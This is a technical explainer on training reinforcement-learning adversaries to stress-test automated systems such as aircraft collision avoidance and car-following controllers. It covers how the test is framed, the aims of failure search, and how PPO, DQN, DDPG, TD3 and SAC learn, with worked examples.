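# Reinforcement learning algorithms for training adversarial agents in safety testing

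## What does it mean to train one agent to make another system fail?

Adversarial testing with reinforcement learning looks for faults in an automated system, such as the software that drives a car, by training a second program to provoke them. Developers place both programs in a simulator. The system under test does its ordinary job, such as following the car ahead or keeping an aircraft clear of other traffic. The second program, the adversary, controls part of the surroundings and receives a numerical reward when the system under test fails. The developers decide beforehand what counts as a failure, for example a collision or two aircraft passing closer than a set distance. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward, so the adversary gets better at causing failures over thousands of simulated runs.

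The approach comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close and was then under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration. The tests used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its simulations on the promising branches. The search steered the random elements of simulated encounters towards near mid-air collisions, defined as passes within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. It found encounters in which three aircraft all received the same climb rate and closed on one another without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of that fault, which is some evidence that the search finds real faults.

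In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk and tried a neural network in place of the tree search. Around the same time, in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir trained a car in a racing simulator to hit other cars, and compared two driving programs by how long it took to hit the cars they drove. Researchers have since applied the same setup to games and to language models, where the adversary's action is a piece of text.

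### The test as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes a state, which describes the current situation, and picks an action. The process then moves to the next state and gives the agent a reward, which is a single number. The next state may be partly random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This is called the Markov property. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish.

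The agent learns to maximise the return, the sum of an episode's rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

A test has two decision-makers, though, and this description has room for only one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, therefore start from a two-player game, in which the next state depends on both players' actions, and freeze one of the players. If the system under test chooses action b in state s with fixed probability π(b | s), the adversary faces these transition probabilities:

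P_adv(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum already accounts for the system's choices, so the adversary can treat the tested driver as part of the environment, like the grip of the tyres. Any algorithm that can solve a one-player problem can therefore train the adversary. Training requires the ability to run the system, but not access to its code or network weights. Nobody can write down π for a large driving program, so the adversary has to learn its best policy from simulated episodes rather than compute it from the formula.

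Freezing the system under test resembles real practice. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it. If the system kept learning during the test, the adversary's environment would keep changing and the formula above would no longer hold.

The Markov property is harder to satisfy. A system under test may carry memory from one step to the next, as the ACAS X prototype did, and that prototype was a compiled program whose internal state was hidden. In such cases the adversary sees only part of the true state, and the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. Lee and colleagues got around this in the 2015 study by letting the search choose the simulator's random draws. Replaying the same list of draws always reproduced the same situation, so the list could stand in for the state.

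### Two cars in one lane

In one example, two cars share a lane of a simulated motorway. The adversary drives the car in front, and the system under test drives the one behind and should keep a safe distance. The state consists of the gap between the cars, their speeds and the follower's acceleration. The action is the front car's acceleration, within the limits of a real car. An episode lasts 100 steps unless a collision ends it sooner. Before training, the adversary accelerates and brakes roughly at random, and 1 episode in 100 ends in a collision.

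The simplest reward is 1 for a collision and 0 at every other step. With γ = 0.99, a collision on the 20th step gives a return of 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83, and a collision on the last step gives 0.99⁹⁹, about 0.37, so discounting alone favours early crashes. The untrained adversary causes a collision in one episode in 100, and each episode lasts about 100 steps, so roughly one step in 10,000 carries any reward to learn from.

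Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden ran a test very close to this one in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*. They used two neural networks as followers, one trained by imitating examples of driving and the other by reinforcement learning. The adversary observed the follower's speed and acceleration, the relative speed, and the time headway (the gap divided by the follower's speed), and set the front car's acceleration every 40 milliseconds. Neither follower had crashed in earlier tests, which put each through ten hours of hand-designed manoeuvres. The imitation network had looked safer in those tests, with a smallest headway of 1.74 seconds against 1.11. Over 100,000 adversarial episodes, the imitation network crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement learning network 16 times.

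The reversed ranking is the useful result. The comparison with manual testing is weaker than it looks from the totals, because the adversarial episodes added up to more than 8,000 simulated hours. Against the imitation network, the first collision came after an average of 245 to 1,031 five-minute episodes, depending on the speeds the experimenters allowed the front car. Even 245 episodes take about 20 hours, so ten hours of adversarial training would probably have found no collisions either.

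### Why a policy and not a list of scenarios

The older way to test a follower is to write down scenarios, each with an initial gap, an initial speed, a moment at which the front car brakes and how hard it brakes. Ten values of each make 10,000 runs, which a simulator can get through, but the front car in these scenarios can't react to what the follower does. In one of Kuutti and colleagues' training runs, the adversary sped up and slowed down repeatedly until the follower came up behind it under strong acceleration, and only then braked as hard as it could. This exposed a flaw in the imitation network, which kept accelerating whenever its headway exceeded two seconds, even if the car in front was already slowing. The right moment to brake depended on what the follower had just done, so a script could have hit it only by luck.

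One could instead search over whole sequences of moves. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, by Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), the adversary can only slow down, cruise or speed up. Even with just these three actions, 100 steps would allow 3¹⁰⁰ sequences, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Optimisers can still find good ones, but Guo and colleagues object that a trajectory found this way stays fixed once computed, and that each new scenario requires solving the problem again.

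A policy maps the current state to a move instead of listing sequences. What the adversary learns about closing gaps at step 30 therefore also applies at step 70, and if the road is more slippery than last time, the adversary reacts to the follower's actual position. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that many reinforcement learning algorithms need only a simulator that can reset and step forward, whereas many planning methods must be able to restore an arbitrary state. They add that the reinforcement learning algorithms can need a great many simulated steps and a complicated, sometimes brittle, training procedure.

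Reinforcement learning isn't always worth the extra effort. If the adversary makes only a single choice at the start of the test, it has no sequence of actions to learn. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), the adversary picks only the starting conditions, such as the shape of a race track or the initial posture of a simulated humanoid.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the failure rate

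Corso and colleagues separate three aims. Falsification means finding any complete sequence of the adversary's moves, x, that makes the system fail. Most-likely-failure analysis means finding the failing sequence with the highest real-world probability, p(x). Failure probability estimation means adding up p(x) over all failing sequences, which gives the chance that an ordinary episode ends in failure.

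The first aim can be too easy to meet. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many domains some failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it. Adaptive stress testing therefore rewards the adversary for likely moves as well as for failures. This requires a model of p, built from data or expert judgement, and the quality of the results depends on the quality of that model.

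Neither of the first two aims yields a failure rate. Suppose that when real drivers are in front of the tested car, full braking from top speed causes a crash once in a million episodes, and a slow loss of speed that the follower misjudges causes one once in 10,000. The adversary earns the same reward for either. If it finds the hard braking first, it might learn to cause a crash that way in 95 episodes out of 100. It has then succeeded at falsification, but the 95% measures the adversary's skill. The true crash rate is about 1 in 9,900, and nearly all of those crashes come from the slow loss of speed, which the adversary never uses. (The starting figure of 1 in 100 isn't a real-world crash rate either, since it describes random acceleration and braking.) A search for the most likely failure would find the slow loss of speed, which is more informative, but many rarer patterns could together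 cause more crashes.

Published figures are easy to misread in this way. The 2015 search found near mid-air collisions in 18% of two-aircraft encounters, but those encounters came from a model that sets aircraft on courses likely to produce conflicts, and the search then had 2,000 iterations to make each one more dangerous. The same study also estimated, from 1.5 million encounters without adversarial search, that ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision to 0.28% of what it was with no avoidance system.

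A tester can sometimes estimate the real failure rate from an adversary's episodes by importance sampling. If a sequence x has probability p(x) in real operation and q(x) under the adversary, each failure is weighted by p(x)/q(x), so a crash that the adversary makes a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a crash. The average weight over all episodes, counting those without a failure as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate if q(x) is above zero for every failing sequence that can occur in real operation. The adversary in the example never produces some of those sequences, so reweighting its crashes would give a rate of 1 in a million, about a hundred times too low.

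Adversaries tend to settle on a narrow set of failures like this. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as the general drawback of falsification methods, and Kuutti and colleagues saw each training run settle on one way of crashing, which differed between runs. Plain random testing doesn't have this bias, but it is slow. Uesato and colleagues estimate that it takes at least about 1/ε episodes to have any confidence that the failure rate is below ε. For a car that should crash less than once in 100 million miles, that means at least 100 million miles of driving.

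### Acting in the scene and altering observations

So far the adversary has moved a car, and the follower has seen that car correctly. Another kind of adversary changes what the system under test observes without changing the scene itself. In the two-car example, it might add as much as half a metre to the follower's reading of the gap. The follower then brakes late because its reading is larger than the real gap.

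Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study this second kind in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. In each true state s, the adversary picks a false observation from a small permitted set around s. The system acts on the false observation, and the simulator moves on from the true state. With the system frozen, this too reduces to a one-player Markov decision process, in which the adversary's action is the false observation. In a small grid world, they computed a policy exactly, and it reached its target without trouble. An adversary that could shift the observed position by a single cell repeatedly sent it into a trap. Because the policy was computed without a neural network, the weakness lay in the policy itself rather than in a network's approximation errors.

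The two kinds of adversary differ more in their means than in their effects. Gleave and colleagues trained physical adversaries in simulated contests between humanoid robots. In one contest, a runner must get past a blocker. The trained blocker fell to the ground, never stood up, and won 86% of episodes, while an ordinary blocker won 47%. When the experimenters replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed value, the runner won 99% of the time. The blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw, but it did so using only its own body, as any real opponent could.

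What a failure shows about the tested system depends on the kind of adversary. Kuutti and colleagues deliberately left the follower's observations untouched so that a collision would count against the follower. But even a physically realistic failure may not be the tested system's fault. In two of Koren and colleagues' three crosswalk scenarios, the pedestrian was at fault, and only the third revealed a flaw to fix, which was that the car ignored people until they had stepped into the road. When the adversary alters observations, the errors it introduces might never occur in practice, so testers limit what it can do. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) caps the size of each alteration. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) gives the adversary an attack budget, partly because real disturbances are infrequent. The budget forces the adversary to save its interference for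 dangerous moments.

One adversary can also control both a system's surroundings and its sensor noise. Koren and colleagues' adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors, with one probability model covering both. Their neural network used the noise sparingly and caused collisions mainly by moving the pedestrians.

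## How do PPO, DDPG and TD3 learn?

Training changes the weights of an adversary's policy network to increase the return, whether the adversary moves a car or distorts a sensor reading. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) tries out actions and raises the probability of those that turn out well. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its successor, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), train a second network to predict the return of any action and shift the policy towards actions with high predicted returns.

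### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's weights and J(θ) for its average return. That average is a sum over all possible episodes x, each weighted by its probability:

J(θ) = Σ_x P_θ(x) · G(x)

The gradient ∇J lists how much J changes with a small change in each weight, so a small step along it raises the average return. The return G(x) of a given episode does not depend on θ. Only the episode's probability does:

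∇J = Σ_x ∇P_θ(x) · G(x)

Nobody can sum over every possible episode, but a simulator can run a few hundred and average over them. To turn the sum into an average, one uses the fact that the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative divided by the value, so ∇P = P · ∇log P:

∇J = Σ_x P_θ(x) · ∇log P_θ(x) · G(x)

This is the average of ∇log P_θ(x) · G(x) over the episodes that the policy actually produces.

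The probability of an episode is a long product. It contains the probability of the starting state and then, for each step, the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the simulator moves to the next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's own terms contain θ. The rest vanish from the gradient:

∇J = average of Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · G(x)

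The gradient no longer contains terms for the tested driver's decisions or the simulator's transition probabilities, so the adversary can learn without the driver's code. An action can't influence rewards that came before it, so algorithms weight the action at step t by R_t, the return from that step onwards. The resulting method, REINFORCE (1992), runs an episode and then raises the log-probability of each action taken in proportion to the return that followed it.

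REINFORCE is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the follower is already in trouble, and braking now leads to an average return of 0.8 and cruising to 0.7. Both numbers are positive, so every sample of either action pushes its probability up, and braking wins only because its pushes are slightly larger. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual cure, which is to subtract a baseline b(s) that depends on the state but not on the action. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 whatever the weights are:

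Σ_a π_θ(a | s) · ∇log π_θ(a | s) = Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

With a baseline of 0.75, braking gets +0.05 and cruising gets −0.05, so on average each action now moves in the right direction.

A natural baseline is V(s), the return to expect from state s under the current policy. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. If Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, the difference

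A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

is the advantage of a, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average action in that state. R_t − V(s_t) is one estimate of the advantage. Methods that train a policy and a critic together go by the name actor-critic, with the policy as the actor.

R_t still includes all the luck of the rest of the episode. A less noisy estimate looks only one step ahead and relies on the critic for everything after that:

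δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Generalized advantage estimation blends short and long views with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) explains that at λ = 1 the gradient estimate is noisy, but the critic's errors don't bias it. Lowering λ to 0 reduces the noise but lets any error in the critic bias the gradient. A common choice is λ = 0.95 with γ = 0.99.

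The choice of λ matters for attacks that need preparation. For example, a front car might lure the follower into speeding up and make it crash 40 steps later. If the critic didn't predict the crash, the prediction error at the end counts towards the luring move with a weight of (γλ)⁴⁰. With the usual settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that is about 0.09, compared with 0.67 at λ = 1. So with the usual settings, the adversary learns long attacks mostly through a critic that has learned to assign high values to half-finished attacks.

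### PPO's clipped objective

The policy gradient is an average over episodes from the current policy. One update changes the policy, and the data no longer match it. Methods that learn only from data gathered by the current policy, or a very recent version of it, are on-policy, and in their strictest form they throw a batch away after a single update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, looked for a safe way to make many updates from one batch. They start from the ratio between an action's new and old probability,

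ρ_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

and maximise the average of ρ_t · Â_t. At the old weights this has the same gradient as before. Further away, the old data say less and less about the new policy, and nothing in the formula stops the weights from going there. On seven simulated robot tasks, unrestricted updates scored −0.39 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. One of the tasks caused the negative average: training left the policy there much worse than random.

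PPO limits the ratio instead:

L = average of min( ρ_t · Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_t )

The clip function raises ratios below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers ratios above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the average score on the same seven tasks was 0.82.

The minimum makes the rule lopsided. Suppose, for example, that the front car braked hard in some state. The old policy gave that action a probability of 0.10, and after a few updates the new policy gives it 0.15. The ratio is 1.5, which clipping reduces to 1.2.

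If the advantage is +2, the unclipped term is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the minimum is 2.4. Raising the probability further, to 0.16, leaves it at 2.4 because the minimum no longer depends on the ratio. The gradient for this sample is therefore zero, and the sample no longer contributes to the policy update.

If the advantage is −2, the unclipped term is −3.0 and the clipped term is −2.4, so the minimum is −3.0. This term still depends on the ratio. It would be −3.2 at a probability of 0.16 and −2.8 at 0.14, so the gradient is nonzero and the update lowers the probability.

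In the first case, the policy has already changed a lot in the direction the batch supports, and changing it further would mean relying on outdated data. In the second, the policy has made a bad action more likely, perhaps as a side effect of other samples, and training must be able to reverse that. The same logic applies when a probability falls. If it drops from 0.10 to 0.05, the gradient becomes zero for a bad action but remains for a good one.

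The ratio can leave the permitted range despite clipping, as it does in the example, where it is 1.5. This can happen because all actions share the same network weights, so one large step changes all their probabilities. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to a trust region, a bound on how far one update may move the policy. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization, enforced such a bound with much more computation.

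In the robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues, each round of PPO ran the policy for 2,048 steps, computed the advantages, and made ten passes over the batch in groups of 64 transitions. A transition records the state, action, reward and next state for one step. PPO therefore makes 320 updates per batch and then discards the data. In the two-car test, 2,048 steps are about 20 episodes. While only 1 episode in 100 ends in a collision, about four batches in five contain no collision. When a batch does contain one, PPO trains the adversary on it for ten passes before discarding it.

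PPO explores by drawing its actions at random from the policy. If there are three possible moves, the network outputs a probability for each. For a continuous action such as acceleration, it outputs the mean of a normal distribution, whose spread is also adjustable. Many implementations add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Mnih and colleagues found that such a bonus keeps the policy from settling too early on a poor choice.

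Some related algorithms differ from PPO mainly in how they gather data. A3C, from the same 2016 paper, runs many copies of the agent in parallel, and each copy updates a shared set of weights after every few steps. A2C makes the copies wait for one another and updates once for all of them. Schulman and colleagues found that it performed at least as well as A3C. However, the slowest simulation delays the rest, which is a real drawback in adversarial testing, where some episodes end early in a crash and others run to the full length. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) lets up to thousands of machines send recorded steps to a central learner. Because the learner's policy has changed by the time the steps arrive, the learner uses capped probability ratios to correct for the difference. GRPO, a variant of PPO for language models, compares several answers to the same prompt instead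 of using a critic.

### Q-learning and DQN

Q-learning needs no policy network. It learns Q*(s, a), the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state. An agent with Q* picks the action with the highest value. To learn Q*, the algorithm takes a transition, computes the target y = r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) from its current estimates, and moves Q(s, a) towards y by reducing the squared difference (y − Q(s, a))². If the episode ended at that step, the target is r.

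When an algorithm learns value estimates from other estimates, a reward is slow to affect the values of earlier moves. The first collision raises the value of only the last move before it. The move before that gains value only in a later update, and so on back through the episode. A lure that leads to a collision 40 steps later needs at least 40 such updates in the right order before it gains value, unless the target adds up the rewards of several steps at once, as it does in many implementations.

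The one-step target assumes the best next move, so it doesn't matter which policy chose the action in the recorded transition. This makes Q-learning off-policy, meaning it can learn from data that older or quite different policies gathered. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) built the deep Q-network (DQN) on this property in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their network took in screen images from seven video games and had one output for each possible action, so a single pass gave all the values needed for the maximum. To explore, the agent chose every action at random at first, and one in ten after the first million frames.

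DQN stores its most recent transitions (a million in the original experiments) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for this. First, each transition contributes to many updates. Second, random sampling breaks up the strong similarity between neighbouring steps, which would otherwise make the updates noisy. Third, the buffer mixes data from many past policies. Without that mix, a front car that currently prefers braking would train almost entirely on data about braking, and might never learn that another action was better.

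DQN would suit the three-move adversary that Guo and colleagues built, but the way the 2013 video game experiments handled rewards would not. To use the same settings for every game, those experiments converted all rewards to +1, 0 or −1, so the agent could not tell a large reward from a small one. An adversary that receives a bonus for a collision and a small penalty for each unlikely move needs to learn from the size of each reward.

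### DDPG: an actor for continuous actions

Finding the maximum over actions is easy with three moves, but a continuous range would require a search for the best acceleration at every step. Dividing the range into levels works for one front car, but the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of controls. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, which has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions even if each joint has only three settings. An adversary that steers and accelerates three cars, with five levels for each control, has 5⁶ = 15,625 actions.

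Their algorithm, DDPG, replaces the search with an actor network μ(s) that outputs one action for each state. The actor is deterministic: the same state always produces the same action. The critic Q(s, a) takes both the state and the action as input, and learns from the target

y = r + γ · Q′(s′, μ′(s′))

This is the Q-learning target with the actor's choice in place of the maximum. The actor then improves by following the critic:

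∇_θ J ≈ average of [ ∇_a Q(s, a) at a = μ_θ(s) ] · ∇_θ μ_θ(s)

The first factor is the slope of the critic's predicted return as the action changes, and the second is how the action changes with the actor's weights. Suppose the front car brakes at 3.0 m/s² in some state, and the critic predicts a return of 0.40 for that action and 0.42 for braking at 3.1 m/s². The slope is positive, so the update makes the car brake slightly harder in that state. PPO would have had to test the harder braking in the simulator to learn this. DDPG uses the critic's prediction instead, which saves simulation when the prediction is right but moves the actor toward worse actions when it is wrong.

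The primes in the target mark target networks, which are slowly changing copies of the critic and the actor. Without them, each update to the critic would also shift the target it is aiming at, and the values could run away. After every update the copies move a small fraction τ of the way towards the originals:

θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′

Lillicrap and colleagues set τ to 0.001. At that value, a target network takes about 700 updates to close half the gap to a fixed original network. Without target networks, DDPG learned very poorly in many of their tasks.

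A deterministic actor doesn't explore on its own, so DDPG adds random noise to its actions during training. The original version used noise that drifts gradually from step to step, to explore better in systems with inertia. At 25 decisions a second, independent noise would switch a car between brake and throttle so quickly that its speed barely changed, whereas drifting noise can hold the brake down for a while. Later work on simulated robots found no benefit from drifting noise, and independent noise is now common. Drifting noise may still help a front car trying to close a gap of many metres.

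DDPG's replay buffer works as in DQN. It holds a million transitions, and DDPG draws 64 of them uniformly at random per simulated step, so it uses each transition about 64 times on average before it drops out of a full buffer. In the two-car test, a million steps are about 10,000 episodes, so a full buffer would hold around 100 collisions even with an untrained adversary. Only one transition in 10,000 would then carry the collision reward, and a batch of 64 would include one about once in 160 updates. Some testers therefore rebalance the buffer towards failure episodes.

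Replay is another reason to keep the system under test frozen. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) points out that old transitions become misleading if other agents keep learning. Its algorithm, MADDPG, gives each agent a critic that sees every agent's actions during training, while each policy still acts on its own observations. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), few people still use MADDPG because newer methods often perform better, but giving the critic extra information has become popular. When a tester is training a single adversary and the developers retrain the driver, the collisions in the buffer come from the old driver, so the adversary should start again with an empty buffer.

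### Why the critic overestimates, and how TD3 responds

The largest of several uncertain estimates is too high on average, even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose two actions each have a true value of 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The larger estimate is 0.6 three times out of four and 0.4 otherwise, so it averages 0.55.

In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, DDPG can overestimate action values even though it takes no explicit maximum. The actor shifts towards actions to which the critic assigns high values, including mistakenly high ones, and this has much the same effect as taking a maximum. They also compared the critic's predictions with the returns the policy actually obtained on two simulated robots, and found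 a clear overestimate in both. The error compounds because an inflated value also inflates the targets for earlier steps, while the actor keeps choosing the overvalued action.

In the two-car test, a collision earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so no true value can exceed 1 and any prediction above 1 is clearly an error. Smaller errors are harder to catch. If the critic wrongly assigns 0.9 to a half-finished manoeuvre, the adversary may repeat it for many episodes without causing a crash. The critic's values are therefore not reliable as crash probabilities.

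TD3 is DDPG with three changes. The most important is a second critic, which learns from the same data but starts from different random weights. Both critics learn from the smaller of their two predictions:

y = r + γ · min( Q′₁(s′, a′), Q′₂(s′, a′) )

Suppose the reward is 0, the discount is 0.99, and the two critics predict 0.9 and 0.6 for the next step. TD3 uses the smaller prediction, so its target is 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. DDPG, with only the first critic, would use 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. Taking the minimum avoids an overestimate of about 0.3 if the true next-step value is 0.6, but causes an underestimate of the same size if it is 0.9.

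Fujimoto and colleagues accept the risk of underrating actions because the actor's updates favour overrated actions and spread their inflated values, but avoid underrated ones. They also note that taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates favours states where those estimates are reliable. That caution is useful for a walking robot but may hinder an adversary. The critics' estimates tend to differ most where data is scarce, as it is for any new kind of failure. TD3 could therefore favour a familiar attack over a better one that it has tried only twice. This is an inference from the formula, since their experiments included no adversaries.

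The second change is to update the actor and the target networks only once for every two updates of the critics. In one experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues held the policy fixed and found that the critic's values converged whether its target network was updated quickly or slowly. When the policy was learning too, fast target updates made the values diverge. Much of the instability therefore comes from training the actor on the critic's values before they are accurate.

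The third change smooths the target. A deterministic actor can latch on to a narrow peak in the critic's predictions, such as one exact braking force rated at 0.9 between neighbours rated at 0.5. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that still builds on TD3, adds that such a policy also explores its range of actions poorly. TD3 therefore adds a little random noise, cut off at a maximum size, to the next action in the target:

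a′ = μ′(s′) + noise

Neighbouring actions get similar values, which flattens the false peak. For an adversary, this favours failures that still happen when its action changes slightly, which are more likely to occur in real traffic. A genuine failure that happens only at one exact braking force also loses value.

How much each change helps depends on the task. On a simulated four-legged robot, full TD3 reached an average return of 4,185. Without the smaller-of-two rule it reached 850, without the delay 3,754 and without the smoothing 4,155. On a simulated running cheetah, removing the smaller-of-two rule did no harm. Fujimoto and colleagues also raised DDPG's return on the cheetah task from about 3,160 to 8,400 by changing only its network design, settings and exploration. A difference in results between two named algorithms can therefore come mostly from their settings.

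### SAC and the reward for randomness

Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps the replay buffer and the two critics but trains a policy that chooses at random. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, add the policy's entropy to the reward at every step:

maximise the average of Σ_t [ r_t + α · H(π(· | s_t)) ]

The entropy H is the average of −log π(a | s), which is zero when the policy always makes the same one of its possible moves and largest when it treats all of them alike. The temperature α sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. The critics' target changes to match:

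y = r + γ · [ min( Q′₁(s′, a′), Q′₂(s′, a′) ) − α · log π(a′ | s′) ]

If the two critics again give 0.9 and 0.6, α is 0.1, and the policy chooses the next action with probability 0.2, the entropy term adds 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.16. This raises the target from 0.594 to about 0.75.

SAC's policy update pulls the probability of each action towards a value proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the temperature. If hard braking has a Q-value of 0.9 and gentle slowing 0.8, a temperature of 0.1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. A DDPG or TD3 adversary would aim for hard braking every time. SAC would do almost the same at a temperature of 0.01, choosing hard braking about 22,000 times as often as gentle slowing. The right temperature also depends on the scale of the rewards. Raising the reward for a collision from 1 to 100 makes the same α a hundred times weaker. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore adjust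 α during training, lowering it when the policy is more random than a chosen target and raising it when it is less random.

An entropy bonus can even discourage the adversary from causing crashes. An adversary that chooses evenly among three moves receives a bonus of about 0.11 per step at α = 0.1. Over 100 steps with γ = 0.99, the bonus adds up to about 7, while a collision gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The adversary therefore maximizes its return by driving at random and avoiding crashes. A lower temperature or a larger collision reward fixes this, but a tester who sees no crashes could easily conclude that the follower is safe.

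SAC's objective has the advantage of allowing several near-best behaviours to coexist, but its policy for continuous actions is usually a normal distribution, which has only one peak. If the follower is vulnerable to both hard braking and sudden acceleration in the same state, but not to cruising, this policy can't make both attacks likely without also making cruising likely. Haarnoja and colleagues mention more flexible distributions that could.

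The evidence on whether SAC or TD3 learns better came from their inventors, and each group found that its own algorithm did better. The TD3 experiments used an early version of SAC. The later version, which borrowed TD3's rule of using the smaller of two value estimates, beat TD3 on the harder robot tasks.

### What these differences mean for an adversary

A deterministic policy tends to repeat one attack. Once training is over and the noise is off, a DDPG or TD3 adversary that starts from the same state in a deterministic simulator produces the same episode every time, so a thousand collisions from that state reveal only one failure. Varying the starting states helps, and so does training several adversaries with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. PPO and SAC adversaries vary their moves by default, though they too can narrow down to one attack. Testers can also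 remove this variety by accident. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated SAC by always taking the policy's mean action, which is sensible for a robot that should walk well but makes an adversary deterministic.

The adversary's randomness also matters when the tester estimates a failure rate, because importance sampling works only if the adversary has some chance of producing every failure that can occur in reality. A DDPG or TD3 adversary run without noise gives nearly every sequence a probability of zero, so its episodes can't be used for this estimate. PPO and SAC already compute the probability of each action, and a normal distribution never rules out an action. But very small probabilities still produce huge importance weights and make the estimate unstable.

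The type of action limits which failures an adversary can trigger. A DQN adversary with three braking levels will miss a fault that appears only between two of those levels. A continuous policy can trigger that fault, but it has to search many more possible actions to find it.

DDPG and TD3 are off-policy, so an adversary trained with them can still learn from an early collision thousands of episodes later. This is valuable when simulation takes a lot of time or compute. PPO can learn from that collision later only if its current policy causes it again. But PPO has no old data to go out of date when developers change the system under test, and its policy doesn't follow the gradient of a critic that may be wrong about actions the adversary has never tried.

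| Algorithm | Actions | Data reuse | Exploration | Main known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Discrete or continuous | Several passes over the latest batch | Random draws from the policy, often with an entropy bonus | Discards rare failures along with each batch |
| A2C, A3C | Discrete or continuous | One update per batch | Random draws, often with an entropy bonus | Need new simulation for nearly every update |
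| IMPALA | Discrete or continuous | Slightly outdated recordings, with a correction | Random draws, often with an entropy bonus | Capped ratios pull value estimates towards the older policy |
| DQN | Discrete | Replay buffer | Occasional random moves | Overestimates values; impractical with many or finely graded controls |
| DDPG | Continuous | Replay buffer | Noise added to a deterministic action | Overestimates values; very sensitive to its settings |
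| TD3 | Continuous | Replay buffer | Noise added to a deterministic action | Can underestimate values; tends to repeat one attack |
| SAC | Usually continuous | Replay buffer | Random draws, with entropy as part of the objective | Depends on the temperature and the scale of the rewards |
| MADDPG | Usually continuous | Replay buffer | Noise added to deterministic actions | Needs every agent's actions in training; newer methods often do better |

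## How does the reward shape the failures that are found?

An adversary that gets a reward of 1 for any collision can easily earn it by driving into the tested car. On a motorway with several lanes, it can swerve sideways at the last moment, when no driver could avoid it. The tester learns nothing about the tested car from this collision, even though the training algorithm has worked perfectly. Switching from PPO to TD3 wouldn't help, because both maximise whatever return the tester defines.

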